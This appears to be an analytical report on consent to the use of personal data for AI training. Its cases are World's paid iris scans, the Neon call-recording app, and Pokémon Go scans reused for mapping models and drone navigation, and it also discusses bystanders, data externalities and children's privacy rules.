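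São Paulo prosecutors relied on that report when they sued Tools for Humanity and a Brazilian Amazon subsidiary in July 2026. *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (Albuquerque, 2026) reports that they want a permanent ban on paying for iris scans, the irreversible deletion of the data and at least 240 million reais in collective damages. That comes to about 600 reais for each person scanned, close to what the company paid them. The prosecutors also allege that Tools for Humanity kept offering benefits inside its app after the ANPD's ban. According to *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026), the company replied that it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilian citizens. A court still has to decide whether the accusations are true.

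Kenya's government acted earlier, ordering the project to stop scanning in August 2023 and citing unclear storage of the scans and the uncertain value of the currency (Sherman, 2025, *Paying for Iris Scans*). In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there and barred it from using cryptocurrency to induce people to agree.

Fortune (2025) also listed bans in Spain and Hong Kong and investigations in Germany and Argentina. The 2026 file on the company from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, is titled a warning. It contains a letter in which Tools for Humanity describes improvements such as publishing the Orb's hardware design and giving users custody of their biometric data.

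Not all these authorities objected to payment. The Philippine National Privacy Commission came closest to the ANPD's reasoning on referrals. It ordered a halt to the collection of biometric data and said the referral rewards exploited "socioeconomic vulnerabilities". Biometric Update reported that World would appeal. The commission also considered the scans unnecessary for showing that someone is human, an objection that changing the amount paid would not resolve.

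### Checking identity and training models

World scans people's eyes mainly to check for duplicates. Software turns pictures of a person's eyes into a numerical code, and the network compares it with existing members' codes so that nobody registers twice. A company can do this without adding the pictures to a training corpus.

According to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy*, the company collects the Orb's data "solely for the purpose of verifying your World ID", sends an encrypted copy to the user's phone and deletes the original from the Orb within seconds. The company told Ferreira and do Carmo that outside institutions, including universities, hold the anonymised data that remains. An expert at a council hearing questioned how anonymous this data is. According to Correio da Manhã's *CPI da Íris ouve empresa sobre coleta de dados biométricos* (2026), investigations in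 Europe had suggested that the institutions holding the fragments of each code had ties to the project, so someone might be able to reassemble the codes.

Training requires the company to keep images. Before the currency launched, BuzzFeed News reported that the project had stored almost half a million iris scans to train its algorithms. According to a later white paper quoted by Biometric Update, the company stored images only if users gave explicit consent "to help improve the system for everyone". A separate Tools for Humanity notice also relies on explicit consent for images that people give for research and development. Asking for this consent separately is much better than including training in the main agreement, though Biometric Update's contributor doubted that people in places with low literacy could make an educated decision.

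In Brazil, the company told Ferreira and do Carmo that the scans helped train systems for verifying people's identities, and an employee told do Carmo that the data would "improve the technology in the future". Biometric Update's *Brazilian parliamentary commission extends investigation into Tools for Humanity* reports that, according to the chair of the council inquiry, the company had admitted that its work in São Paulo was aimed at developing a product. These accounts don't establish how many Brazilian iris scans, if any, were used for training. The Brazilian case is therefore much better evidence about consent to a paid scan than about consent to training.

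### Neon's open offer

The purpose of the phone app Neon was much clearer. It paid people to record their calls so that it could sell the recordings to AI companies. Under its terms, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls, sells data* (2025), the recordings were for "developing, training, testing, and improving machine learning models". In late September 2025 Neon was the second most popular app in Apple's US App Store.

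Neon paid 15 cents a minute when only one person on the call used the app and 30 cents when both did, up to $30 a day. At the higher rate, a user would reach the limit after 100 minutes. One commenter calculated that two friends could talk about "pretend situations" for $18 an hour, roughly two and a half times the federal minimum wage.

Those friends would understand the exchange far better than most people who upload a selfie for a cartoon. They would know that the buyers wanted voices for AI, and they could choose what to say and compare the pay with what else they could do with an hour. A free filter with a vague clause about "service improvement" gives its users none of this, so Neon's offer was a better basis for consent to training, even though it involved more money.

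After first agreeing, Neon's users had less control than the offer suggested. The company promised only a chance to opt out of new uses of their data, so users had to watch for changes in the terms. People who deleted the app without closing their account could still be recorded when other Neon users called them. As this report uses the terms, a Neon user could validly consent to having recordings sold for training without giving fully meaningful consent.

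Then a security flaw let users access other people's data. Neon took down its servers, told users to pause the app and later relaunched it. Users who agreed to sell their conversations to AI companies had not agreed to let strangers access them, and someone deciding whether 15 cents a minute was enough would have wanted to know how well Neon protected the recordings. The flaw does not show, however, that people misunderstood the sale itself.

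### If companies may not pay

A ban on payment could leave people giving away the same data for nothing, while the company keeps the money it would have paid them. Wertheimer's work suggests why this would be odd. If a company may scan willing people without paying them, and they would rather be scanned for 600 reais than for nothing, it is hard to see how the payment wrongs them.

One reply is that many people won't give the data without the money. Sabbat noted that Tools for Humanity had stopped operating in Brazil after the ban, so the ban did not simply turn paid scans into free ones. That outcome suits those who think people should not have been selling their iris data, but it is less help to Gisele, who had looked into the offer and wanted to accept it.

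Sherman, a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argues more broadly against paying people for data. In Sherman's view, wealthy people can afford to refuse, so poor people sell more of their privacy and are watched more closely, and companies and governments can then blame them for selling. Sherman quotes a worker at a Nairobi bus terminal who had heard that people could make money at an Orb booth: "The money will help me. Right now life isn't easy."

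The unfairness is real, but a ban doesn't relieve the worker's poverty and removes one source of income. If the worry is exploitation and the risks are acceptable, higher pay would be the more natural remedy. If the risks are unacceptable, a regulator should stop all collection, since the scans are equally dangerous whether or not people are paid.

Banning payment might still improve the quality of consent. People who accept a scan without payment presumably want the World ID, so their agreement is better evidence that they value the service than a paid agreement would be. Sabbat drew a related distinction between ordinary referral schemes, where customers want a useful service, and World's scheme, which made the biometric data itself the object of the deal.

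That reasoning is harder to apply to training. People upload a selfie because they want the cartoon. If they agree to training with the same tap, the cartoon is in effect their reward for agreeing. A rule that banned only cash rewards would allow this arrangement and favour the companies whose users are least likely to notice that they are exchanging their data for something.

A regulator could instead allow payment under conditions that address the specific concern. Independent reviewers could check the risks before a company recruits anyone, as ethics committees do in medicine. The regulator could also require the company to wait a day between making the offer and collecting the data, so that people have time to find out what they are selling. An app could also give its reward to everyone who plays, whether or not they agree to let their data be used for training.

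## Agreeing to a game and agreeing to later uses

People can agree freely, for a reward they are happy with, without agreeing to what a company later does with their data. An agreement's *scope* is the range of acts it permits. A company that goes beyond that scope needs a new agreement or some other justification, even if the person agreed willingly the first time.

The scope of consent matters for playful apps because a company may find the most valuable use for its data years after collecting it. In the best-documented case, Pokémon Go players filmed streets and statues in return for in-game rewards, and their footage helped train AI models that may one day help military drones navigate.

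### What settles the scope of an agreement

Suppose a host tells a guest to take anything from the fridge, and the guest eats a birthday cake with candles already on it. The host's words covered the cake, but the host didn't mean to offer it, and the guest should have realized that from the candles.

One view is that the scope of consent depends on what the person consenting intended, since consent is supposed to give people control over what is theirs. But other people can't see those intentions. If a host tells a guest to eat anything they like, but silently means "anything except the yoghurt", the guest does nothing wrong by eating a yoghurt.

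Another view is that a person has agreed to whatever the wording they accepted covers. This suits a company with millions of users because the wording is public and easy to check. But the wording can cover much more than anyone would take it to mean, as with the cake, and in an app the company writes it.

The philosopher Tom Dougherty defends a third kind of view in *The Scope of Consent* (2021). He argues that people consent by behaving in a way that expresses their will about what someone else does. The scope of their consent then depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. The candles are evidence of what the host meant. A clause in an app's terms is also evidence, but weak evidence if the company knows hardly anyone reads it.

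The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, contains a similar idea. Under it, a term in a standard-form agreement is not part of the agreement if the company had reason to believe that the customer would have refused to sign had they known the term was there. Courts have applied this mostly to insurance policies.

Chomanski and Lauwaert defend people who skip the terms, but their defence still leaves limits on what those people have agreed to. Similarly, a guest who says "whatever's in the fridge is fine" has agreed to eat any of the food there, but not to wash the host's car.

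### Two tests for reusing data

*Purpose limitation* is the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Under the GDPR, a company deciding whether a new purpose is compatible must consider how closely it relates to the old one, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards are in place. If the company originally relied on consent, it will usually have to ask for consent again.

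How much the rule restricts reuse depends on how narrowly the company states its purpose. A company that collects photos "to make your cartoon" has much less room to reuse them than one that collects them "to develop our technology", although the GDPR requires purposes to be specific. The GDPR also protects only personal data, so a video of a statue may fall outside it once the company has removed passers-by and any link to the player's account. Even then, whether the new use fits the original purpose remains a moral question.

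The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, *contextual integrity*, in 2004. Sharing information meets the test if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Those norms cover who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem in confidence. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed. Something similar happened when dating photos from OkCupid reached an AI company.

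Nissenbaum holds that breaking a setting's norms counts against a new flow of information, but the flow may still be justified if it serves the setting's values and purposes better than the old norms did. Under contextual integrity, a user's clicking to agree therefore doesn't guarantee that a use is acceptable, and a use that nobody expected isn't always wrong.

### How players became mapmakers

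Niantic, an American company, launched Pokémon Go in 2016. Players walk around the real world to find virtual creatures, which appear on their phones as if standing in front of them. The game uses *augmented reality* (AR), which overlays computer graphics on a camera's view.

In June 2020 Niantic was preparing a feature that would encourage players to make 3D scans of real places, and had just bought 6D.ai, a start-up that made AR maps. Carter and Egliston (2020) asked in *Why Pokémon Go's plan to 3D-scan the world is dangerous* whether Pokémon Go was becoming a sophisticated surveillance system. Commercial reuse of the scans was therefore foreseeable, at least to academics who followed the company.

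Rewarded scanning grew quickly in 2021. According to PC Gamer's *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems*, Niantic invited players to scan PokéStops, real locations marked in the game, to "create exciting new AR experiences for Trainers worldwide". Players had to walk around the location while filming it, then upload the video. The rewards included Poffins, a treat for the player's Pokémon. Pokémon GO Hub's *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?* reports that Niantic had to ban people from simply pointing their phones at the ground, so some players were clearly scanning for the rewards.

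Scanning was optional. Niantic asked separately for permission to keep the footage, and players who agreed accepted extra terms, according to the drone news site DroneXL, which cited an investigation by the Dutch newspaper Trouw. PC Gamer quotes the licence as "nonexclusive, transferable, sublicenseable (through multiple tiers), worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual". This allowed Niantic to use the scans forever without paying and to pass the same right to other companies, which could pass it on again.

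Niantic used the scans to build a *visual positioning system* (VPS), which locates a phone by comparing its camera images with a 3D map. The system can pinpoint the phone's position to within centimetres, so a virtual Pikachu left on a bench is still there when the next player arrives.

In November 2024 Niantic announced a more ambitious project, a single large geospatial model. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) explained that the company had already trained over 50 million small neural networks, each covering a single place or part of one. A network trained only on the front of a church could not locate someone standing behind it, but a large model trained on thousands of churches could make a reasonable guess about what the back looked like.

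The announcement opened with an editor's note that scanning was "completely optional" and that "merely walking around playing our games does not train an AI model". It listed robotics and autonomous systems among the model's future uses but did not mention defence.

In 2025 the Saudi-owned company Scopely bought Niantic's games for $3.5 billion, and the mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial. DroneXL reported that Niantic Spatial owned the scans, but *Niantic Spatial Explains Why They Did Not And Cannot Sell Pokemon Go Data* (Parreno, 2026) cited the gaming site Kotaku as saying that Niantic Spatial had no rights to the game's data.

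The company made a narrower statement to PC Gamer, that "Pokémon Go data is not shared with Niantic Spatial" now that Scopely owns the game. That would be true even if Niantic Spatial had kept the old scans and only stopped receiving new ones, though PC Gamer understood the company to mean that it no longer had access to scanning data. Niantic Spatial kept the models, whether or not it kept the videos.

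### Thirty billion images

News reports also disagree about the size of the collection. DroneXL and PC Gamer, both following Trouw, reported about 30 billion scans, while Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map*, reported 30 billion images.

The 30 billion figure refers to images rather than scans. In its company profile, Niantic Spatial describes a model trained on "30+ billion posed real-world images", meaning images stored with the camera's position and direction. The rate of collection is also consistent with this. In 2024 Niantic was receiving about a million scans a week, each containing hundreds of images. At that rate, collecting 30 billion scans would have taken more than 570 years, but collecting 30 billion images, at 300 to a scan, would have taken only about two years.

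The images came from "ground and overhead sensors", and Niantic also collected scans through Scaniverse, a separate scanning app, so players did not supply all of them. The company does not say what share came from Pokémon Go.

### Drones, delivery robots and the dispute of June 2026

On 16 December 2025 Vantor (2025), a defence and intelligence contractor formerly called Maxar Intelligence, announced a partnership with Niantic Spatial. The two companies wanted to help people and machines navigate where GPS fails, including where an enemy has jammed satellite signals. Vantor's software locates a drone by matching its camera feed to Vantor's own 3D terrain data, and Niantic Spatial's VPS does the same for people and vehicles on the ground. Together they would let a drone and a soldier share coordinates. In the joint release, Niantic Spatial said its large geospatial model helps the systems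 work from a shared frame of reference.

Three months later Niantic Spatial (2026) announced that its VPS would guide the delivery robots of Coco Robotics. Gioino put the fleet at roughly 1,000 robots, in cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. A Niantic Spatial spokesperson told her that the company built its first VPS from scans that players had chosen to take, but that "no single source defines the model". Niantic Spatial increasingly trains the model on business customers' data. Parreno's claim that the robots had nothing to do with Pokémon Go's data is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's account of the first VPS.

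Neither deal was secret, but the drone partnership became a scandal only in June 2026, when Trouw connected it to the game. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players* (2026) covered the story in English on 6 June, and the companies spent the following week answering questions.

Vantor told Trouw that it would not use the game's data, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. It told PC Gamer that it was "exploring adapting Niantic Spatial's ground-based Visual Positioning System" and had no access to the Pokémon Go data. It also said that it based its own positioning on 3D data from its satellite imagery.

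In earlier comments to Trouw about a different deal, Niantic Spatial said the scans trained an "early version" of its navigation model. It told PC Gamer that the scans were one part of its models' training data and "were submitted voluntarily by players who opted into the feature" under the terms and privacy policy of the time.

*Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones in war zones?* (Taylor, 2026), a Guardian article, reports that Niantic and Vantor both said Vantor had received no ground scans from the game as part of their partnership. They also said that Niantic had used the scans to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which it builds its products, and that the partnership was at an early stage.

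So Vantor has no Pokémon Go scans, but it may use technology that those scans helped build. It is less clear how much the scans still matter to the version Vantor would adapt. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, told Trouw that development would never have gone so quickly without the scans, but that nobody can trace individual contributions once a model has been trained on them. None of this shows that a military drone has yet flown with the combined system.

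### Testing four uses of the scans

The table applies the three views of scope and the two tests of reuse to what the company did with the scans.

| Use | Players' intention | Licence wording | Reasonable interpretation | Purpose limitation | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the game | Covered | Covered | Covered | Same purpose | Fits |
| General geospatial model | Covered for a few | Covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
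| Delivery robots | Mostly not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Arguable | Breach, perhaps justifiable |
| Military navigation | Mostly not covered | Covered | Not covered | Incompatible | Breach, hard to justify |

The answer under the licence is the same whether the data is used for a Pikachu on a bench or a drone in a war zone, so checking the licence is not much help in finding out what players agreed to.

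The reasonable interpretation of players' consent depends on the information they had. Niantic had invited them to help create AR experiences, inside a game, for a game reward. But it had also asked for separate permission, and players might have inferred from the transferable licence that other companies could get involved. Players who scanned after November 2024 and had read the announcement also knew about robots. However, few players read a company's research blog, and those who did would not have learned about military customers.

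Purpose limitation takes consequences into account, so using players' footage is easier to justify for delivery robots than for drones. Helping a robot find the right doorstep is unlikely to hurt the player who filmed it. Guiding a weapon could contribute to someone's death, and a player might object on grounds of conscience even if it never affected them.

Nissenbaum's test of contextual integrity is awkward to apply here because it concerns flows of information, and the companies deny that any scans flowed to Vantor. But the scans did flow from the game into the training of a general model for outside customers, and the test should apply to that flow. If it covered only scans sent to outsiders, a company could avoid it by training a model on the data and sending out only the model.

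Niantic Spatial's best defence is that people who help train something don't control what it does afterwards. Someone who lets a trainee hairdresser practise on them has no grounds for complaint if the hairdresser later takes a job on an army base. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the volunteer knew they were helping to train a hairdresser, whereas many players thought they were improving a game.

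The most important use is therefore training the general model. If players agreed to train a model for whoever might pay for it, they have a much weaker complaint about its use in drones. If they did not, using it for pizza deliveries also went beyond their consent, though most people mind that less.

### Voluntary scans with an unclear scope

The company has a strong case that scanning was voluntary. Nobody had to scan anything to play, the reward was small, and filming a statue from all sides takes far more deliberate effort than tapping "agree" under a selfie. Floris De Hingh, a Dutch player who spoke to Trouw, even scanned the inside of his own flat.

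De Hingh also said that he had never connected his footage with military drones: "I was just playing a game." The company's statement that players opted in does not address his complaint, which is about the scope of his consent, not whether he took part voluntarily. On scope, the company can cite little except the licence.

Van den Hoven said the players had "clearly been fooled". That goes a little far if it means Niantic was hiding a military plan in 2021. DroneXL points out that Keyhole, an earlier company led by Niantic's founder, John Hanke, took money in 2003 from an investment fund financed by the CIA. This makes the later interest in defence less surprising, but it is not evidence of what Niantic intended when it asked for scans. A company can go beyond what people agreed to by changing its plans, without having deceived them.

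A good cause does not widen the scope either. Van den Hoven thought it would be a good development if the technology helped Ukraine win a just war. Niantic Spatial's *Responsible Innovation Policy* likewise speaks of protecting "people and democracies" and promises to uphold human rights. Many players might agree with those aims and would have been glad to help, but nobody asked them. The company would have to defend military navigation on its merits instead. (The scans may also show passers-by, who had no licence to skip.)

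### Can anyone agree to train a general-purpose model?

A better notice might not have been enough. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people can agree to the initial use of their data for training but cannot meaningfully consent to everything the model may later produce. They call this the *scope problem*, one of three sources of a "consent gap".

Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of an actor who records their voice for a system that reads audiobooks aloud. The trained model could later imitate the actor endorsing a politician, giving financial advice or spouting hate speech. No consent form could list every sentence the model might speak. The link between the original agreement and the model's output also weakens as developers train the model further and adapt it to other jobs. They conclude that this uncertainty may undermine the GDPR's requirement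 that consent be specific.

The argument works best for models that imitate people. A geospatial model does not imitate De Hingh, and it is hard to see how a better map of his local church harms him. He objects to what he helped bring about, a concern that Pistilli and Trevelin discuss less.

Pistilli and Trevelin also set a demanding standard for consent. A voice actor cannot foresee every sentence their voice will be used for, but they can tell audiobooks from political adverts and permit one without the other. The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin question how much protection these offer. Still, the agreements suggest that the useful question is which kinds of use a person has permitted, and a contract can at least partly specify those.

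### What biobanks do differently

Medicine has long accepted consent to uses that nobody can yet describe. A *biobank* stores blood, tissue and health information for future research. Between 2006 and 2010, half a million people joined UK Biobank and agreed to let researchers use their samples and records for health-related studies, most of which no one had thought of yet. Ethicists call this *broad consent*. Under the GDPR's preamble, people may similarly consent to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers cannot fully specify the purpose in advance.

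If half a million people can validly agree to unknown medical studies, it seems that a gamer can also validly agree to unknown uses of a video of a fountain. The gamer has much less at stake, since the video contains no information about their genes.

Defenders of broad consent, however, attach conditions to it. Mats Hansson and colleagues argued in 2006 that broad consent is valid for a biobank if the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies and any change in the biobank's legal or ethical authority. The philosopher Bjørn Hofmann still objected in 2009 that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general.

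The scanning licence had no comparable limits. It was perpetual and did not restrict the scans' use to a field such as games or mapping. No independent board considered whether military navigation was an acceptable use, or whether the split between Scopely and Niantic Spatial should affect what players had agreed to. Niantic Spatial's responsible innovation policy commits the company to ethical conduct but leaves it to judge its own customers. The players gave what is better called *blanket consent*, agreement to more or less anything.

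Niantic could have asked for broad consent instead. Before the first scan, it could have told players that the footage would train navigation models, that it might sell access to those models to other businesses, including robot makers, and that it would ask again before any military use. Players who accepted would have agreed to the delivery robots even if they had never heard of Coco. The promise to ask again would also have had to bind any company that acquired the scans or the models in a sale.

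## People in the data who never agreed

A Pokémon Go player who accepts every future use of a scan cannot consent for a stranger captured on a bench in that scan. One person can consent for another only with some authority to do so, such as a power of attorney or parental responsibility, and downloading an app doesn't give a player that authority. A company could therefore have perfect consent from every user and still hold data on many people who never consented.

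The app records some of these people directly, like a friend in a group selfie. Others don't appear at all, but the company can infer things about them from data on similar people. Children may tap "agree" themselves, but they are too young for their agreement to count.

### Friends, callers and passers-by

Someone who uploads a group photo to a cartoon filter gives the app several people's faces. The friends may have posed happily, but for an album or a group chat. The MIT students who passed on friends' email addresses also decided for other people, though with less at stake. Apps' terms often require users to promise that everyone in their uploads has given permission. That promise may help the company blame the user later, but it gives the friends no say, and the company has little reason to believe it.

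Phone calls can reveal a lot about people who never agreed to be recorded. American federal law generally lets one party record a call without telling the other, while roughly a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent. Where one party's consent is enough, a user of an app like Neon can lawfully record a conversation with someone who has agreed to nothing. Even if the app records only its user's side, a remark such as "I'm so sorry about the biopsy" can reveal medical information about the other person.

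The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so people don't need a legal basis to photograph friends on holiday. A company that trains a model on the pictures isn't exempt. It needs its own legal basis for using the faces of people in the background, and it can hardly rely on their consent because it has no way to contact them.

### The objection from ordinary photography

A tourist's picture of the Trevi Fountain may include fifty strangers. If everyone in the frame had to agree first, tourists could not take such pictures, journalists could not photograph demonstrations, and parents could not film school plays. Most people accept that anyone who walks through a public square may end up in someone's photo, so a theory of consent that rules this out must be wrong.

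One reply is that permission is needed only when a use risks enough harm. Appearing in the background of someone's holiday album hardly affects a stranger, but a company that trains face-recognition software on the same photo is helping to build a tool that could identify that stranger years later. This distinction seems right, but somebody has to set the threshold, and small harms from many companies can add up.

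Blurring faces avoids some of these disputes. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, blurred the faces in a standard collection of photographs used to train image-recognition software. Most of its categories are objects and animals, and people appear in many pictures only by chance. The blurring lowered the software's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. A company that wants maps of fountains can therefore probably do without the tourists' faces. A company that makes portrait filters needs the user's face but could blur everyone else's. Friends may still recognise someone whose face is blurred by their coat or front garden.

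Another reply is to restrict what companies extract from photos, rather than photography itself. Illinois's biometric privacy act does roughly this. Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued under the act because friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software had computed a numerical "face signature" from each face to check whether it matched a user. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to seek consent from strangers. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning because the act also protects non-users. Facebook still won, because the court found that its face signatures could not identify non-users.

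A limit on extraction is easier to enforce than a general duty to ask everyone. But it may not cover some training, because a model can learn to draw faces from millions of photos without producing a template that identifies any one person. A regulator would still need a harm threshold to decide whether that training is acceptable.

The photography objection refutes the idea that everyone in a picture must always agree. But it doesn't support a company's claim that the people in its corpus agreed, because the strangers in it haven't agreed.

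### What one person's data reveals about another

Blurring faces and banning face templates don't protect people who were never in the picture. One person's disclosure can affect what a company can learn about others, an effect called a *data externality*. For example, a woman who takes a genetic test also reveals something about her brother's risk of inherited disease.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) modelled how these externalities affect the price of data. In the model, a company wants to predict a number about each person, such as a health risk, and each person has data that shows that number with random error. The company's uncertainty is measured by its mean squared error, the average of its squared prediction errors. As that error falls, the company gains and the person loses privacy, both in proportion to the fall.

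Suppose Ada and Ben are siblings whose health risks have a correlation of 0.9, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each would lose $100 worth of privacy if the company could predict their risk perfectly, and the company would gain $40 from each perfect prediction. The table uses the simplest version of the model, in which people's risks vary as much as the random errors in their data.

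| Who shares data | Company's remaining error about Ben | Ben's loss of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | $0 |
| Only Ben | 50% | $50.00 |
| Only Ada | 59.5% | $40.50 |
| Both | 37.3% | $62.70 |

Ben won't sell his data for less than $50 if Ada keeps hers. If she sells, he loses $40.50 worth of privacy without being asked or paid. Selling his own data would then cost him only another $22.20, so his lowest price drops to that amount, even though he cares about privacy as much as before.

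In general, if perfect prediction would cost Ben *v* and the correlation is *ρ*, his lowest price once Ada has sold is

*v*(2 − *ρ*²)² ÷ [2(4 − *ρ*²)]

With no correlation this comes to half of *v*, or $50. At 0.9 it comes to 22.2 per cent of *v*.

Ada is in the same position, so the company can offer each sibling $22.20. It pays about $44 for both siblings' data, less than the $50 it would need to pay for one sibling's alone. The information is worth about $50 to the company, so it makes a profit of about $6. Each sibling ends up $40.50 worse off. They would have done better to refuse together, but neither gains by refusing alone, which is one argument for collective decisions about data. If their risks had been unrelated, there would have been no sale, because Ben's data would have been worth only $20 to the company.

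This is another reason to distrust the revealed-preference argument. Ada's sale had left Ben with less privacy to protect, so an economist who saw him accept $22.20 might wrongly conclude that he doesn't value privacy much.

### How far the model applies

The company in this example makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. At $22.20, the siblings could also both refuse, since each would want $50 if the other refused. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when more than one outcome is possible, the company gets the one it prefers. This assumption favors the company, but a popular app whose users expect everyone else to join may be in a similar position. They also study two competing companies and find that competition does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

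The model also assumes that people understand how much other people's data reveals about them. The paper gets similar results under a slightly weaker assumption, that people know only which correlations are possible and how likely each is. But many users of playful apps have never thought about this. If they give away a selfie for nothing, not knowing about the training is probably a simpler explanation than a careful judgement that other people's data has already exposed them.

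The correlation of 0.9 is also invented, and the paper does not measure how much one person's selfie reveals about another. Much weaker correlations can still matter. One of the paper's examples has two groups of ten people. Members of the first group lose slightly less from disclosure than the company gains, while members of the second value their privacy more. If members of the second group lose five times what the company gains, the paper's formula implies that a correlation of only 0.08 between the groups is enough for the data market to do more harm than good.

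AI training fits the model imperfectly. In the model, Ada's data alone reveals something about Ben, but an AI system trained on strangers' faces usually needs a picture of Ben to estimate his age or mood. A friend's group selfie could provide that picture.

Externalities can also benefit people. If perfect prediction would cost Ada and Ben only $20 each, sharing would create about $25 more value than it destroyed. That outcome would be efficient under the model, although the company would take all the gain and each sibling would be about $8 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues count the company's gain as a benefit to society, which not everyone will accept.

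*The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes a case in which consumers can benefit from one another's data. For example, shoppers might try on running shoes on the same soft carpet, which makes every pair feel comfortable. By comparing impressions, they can allow for the carpet and choose better shoes. If their tastes are unrelated, the seller can't work out what one shopper likes from the others' impressions alone. But if they all have the same tastes and already know them well, the others' data mainly helps the seller, and each shopper is worse off when the rest share. Training data can help outsiders in a similar way. More varied photographs might have stopped FaceApp's "hot" filter from lightening skin, even for users whose photos were never in the training set.

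Acemoglu and colleagues propose having a trusted intermediary process everyone's data before the company sees it. The intermediary would remove whatever the sellers' data reveals about people who refuse to sell, while keeping what it reveals about the sellers. But the intermediary needs the refusers' data to do this, so Ben would have to hand over his health data to stop Ada's from exposing him. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme works only if the intermediary is completely reliable.

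### Children and the people who decide for them

A ten-year-old who enjoys a cartoon filter can't sensibly weigh what companies might do with a picture of their face over the next fifty years. If an online service offered to children relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent to give or authorise it for anyone under 16, although member countries may lower the age to 13. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. It covers commercial services directed to children, and general services whose operators know that a particular user is under 13.

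A parent who consents for a child ought to act in the child's interests. American rules for federally funded medical research limit what parents can consent to. A study that offers a child no direct benefit normally can't involve much more than minimal risk, even if the parents approve. Researchers also usually need the agreement of a child who is old enough to give it. No comparable review protects a child whose parent approves a photo app.

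COPPA requires *verifiable parental consent*, so a company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is a parent. *Explaining COPPA* (Rijo, 2026) lists the accepted methods, including a signed form, a card payment, a video call with trained staff, and photo identification matched to a picture of the parent's face. A parent can pass these checks without understanding the privacy notice any better than the adults who skip it when they sign up themselves.

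The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule to require companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's personal information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In the commentary in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the FTC says that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

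A game company that wants to send children's voice recordings to an AI developer must ask their parents specifically about that disclosure. It can ask during sign-up or later, but the parent's agreement must be freely given, informed, specific and unambiguous, much as under the GDPR. The company also can't refuse to let the child play because the parent said no. This is much better than a single "agree" button, because children no longer have to hand over training data to play.

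The new provision requires separate consent only for disclosure, so a company that trains its own model on children's drawings still needs parental consent to collect and use the children's personal information, but not separate consent for the training. Other parts of the rule help a little. Companies can't require a child to give more information than is reasonably needed to take part. Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) notes that the amendments also ban keeping children's data indefinitely and extend the definition of personal information to voiceprints and facial templates.

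COPPA covers information that companies collect online from children, so it does not cover a photo that a parent uploads. It therefore did not apply when parents uploaded photos in 2025 to turn their children into action figures, even though those photos showed the children's faces just as the children's own uploads would have.

Apps also have to find out which users are children, and checking may involve collecting a photo of the user's face. In the 2025 rule, the FTC declined to create an exception for photos used to estimate age. Grande (2026) reports in *FTC Backs Age Verification Use With New Enforcement Stance* that the agency said in February 2026 it would not act against certain services that collect children's information without parental consent solely to verify age. A company that kept those photos to train AI would be using them for more than age verification.

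The separate-consent requirement was still in force in late November 2026, when *US children’s privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use* (Nordqvist, 2026) described how it applies to games. Enforcement against game companies has so far concerned other uses of data. The maker of Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million to settle a complaint that was mainly about its sale of randomised prizes. The complaint also alleged that the company collected children's data without parental consent and shared player identifiers with advertisers and analytics firms. The FTC said the company would have to delete the data of children under 13 unless it got parental consent to keep it.

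California reached a $1.4 million settlement with Jam City, which makes mobile games based on Frozen and Harry Potter, over its handling of children's data. According to the National Law Review, Jam City may no longer sell or share the personal information of users aged 13 to 15 unless they opt in. The opt-in requirement protects teenagers who are too old for COPPA. The case was about advertising, but the requirement should also apply to selling the data to an AI developer.

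## What provenance records and deletion can repair

A *provenance record* documents where data came from, on what terms, and what the company and others have done with it. A record doesn't improve anyone's consent, but without one a company will struggle to put things right when someone objects, because it can't reliably find the photo it has promised to delete or the models it trained on that photo.

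### Following one selfie

Joanna, the invented user who uploaded a selfie to a cartoon-portrait app without opening its privacy policy, might have a record like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Uploaded by the account holder; second face in background |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Terms accepted | Privacy policy, version 7; copy of the upload screen |
| Permitted purposes | Making the portrait; developing the company's and its partners' models |
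| Datasets and models | Portrait set 12, used to train portrait filter 4 |
| Transfers | Licensed on 9 June to a face-recognition firm |
| Withdrawal | Requested 20 August; photo deleted and firm told 22 August |

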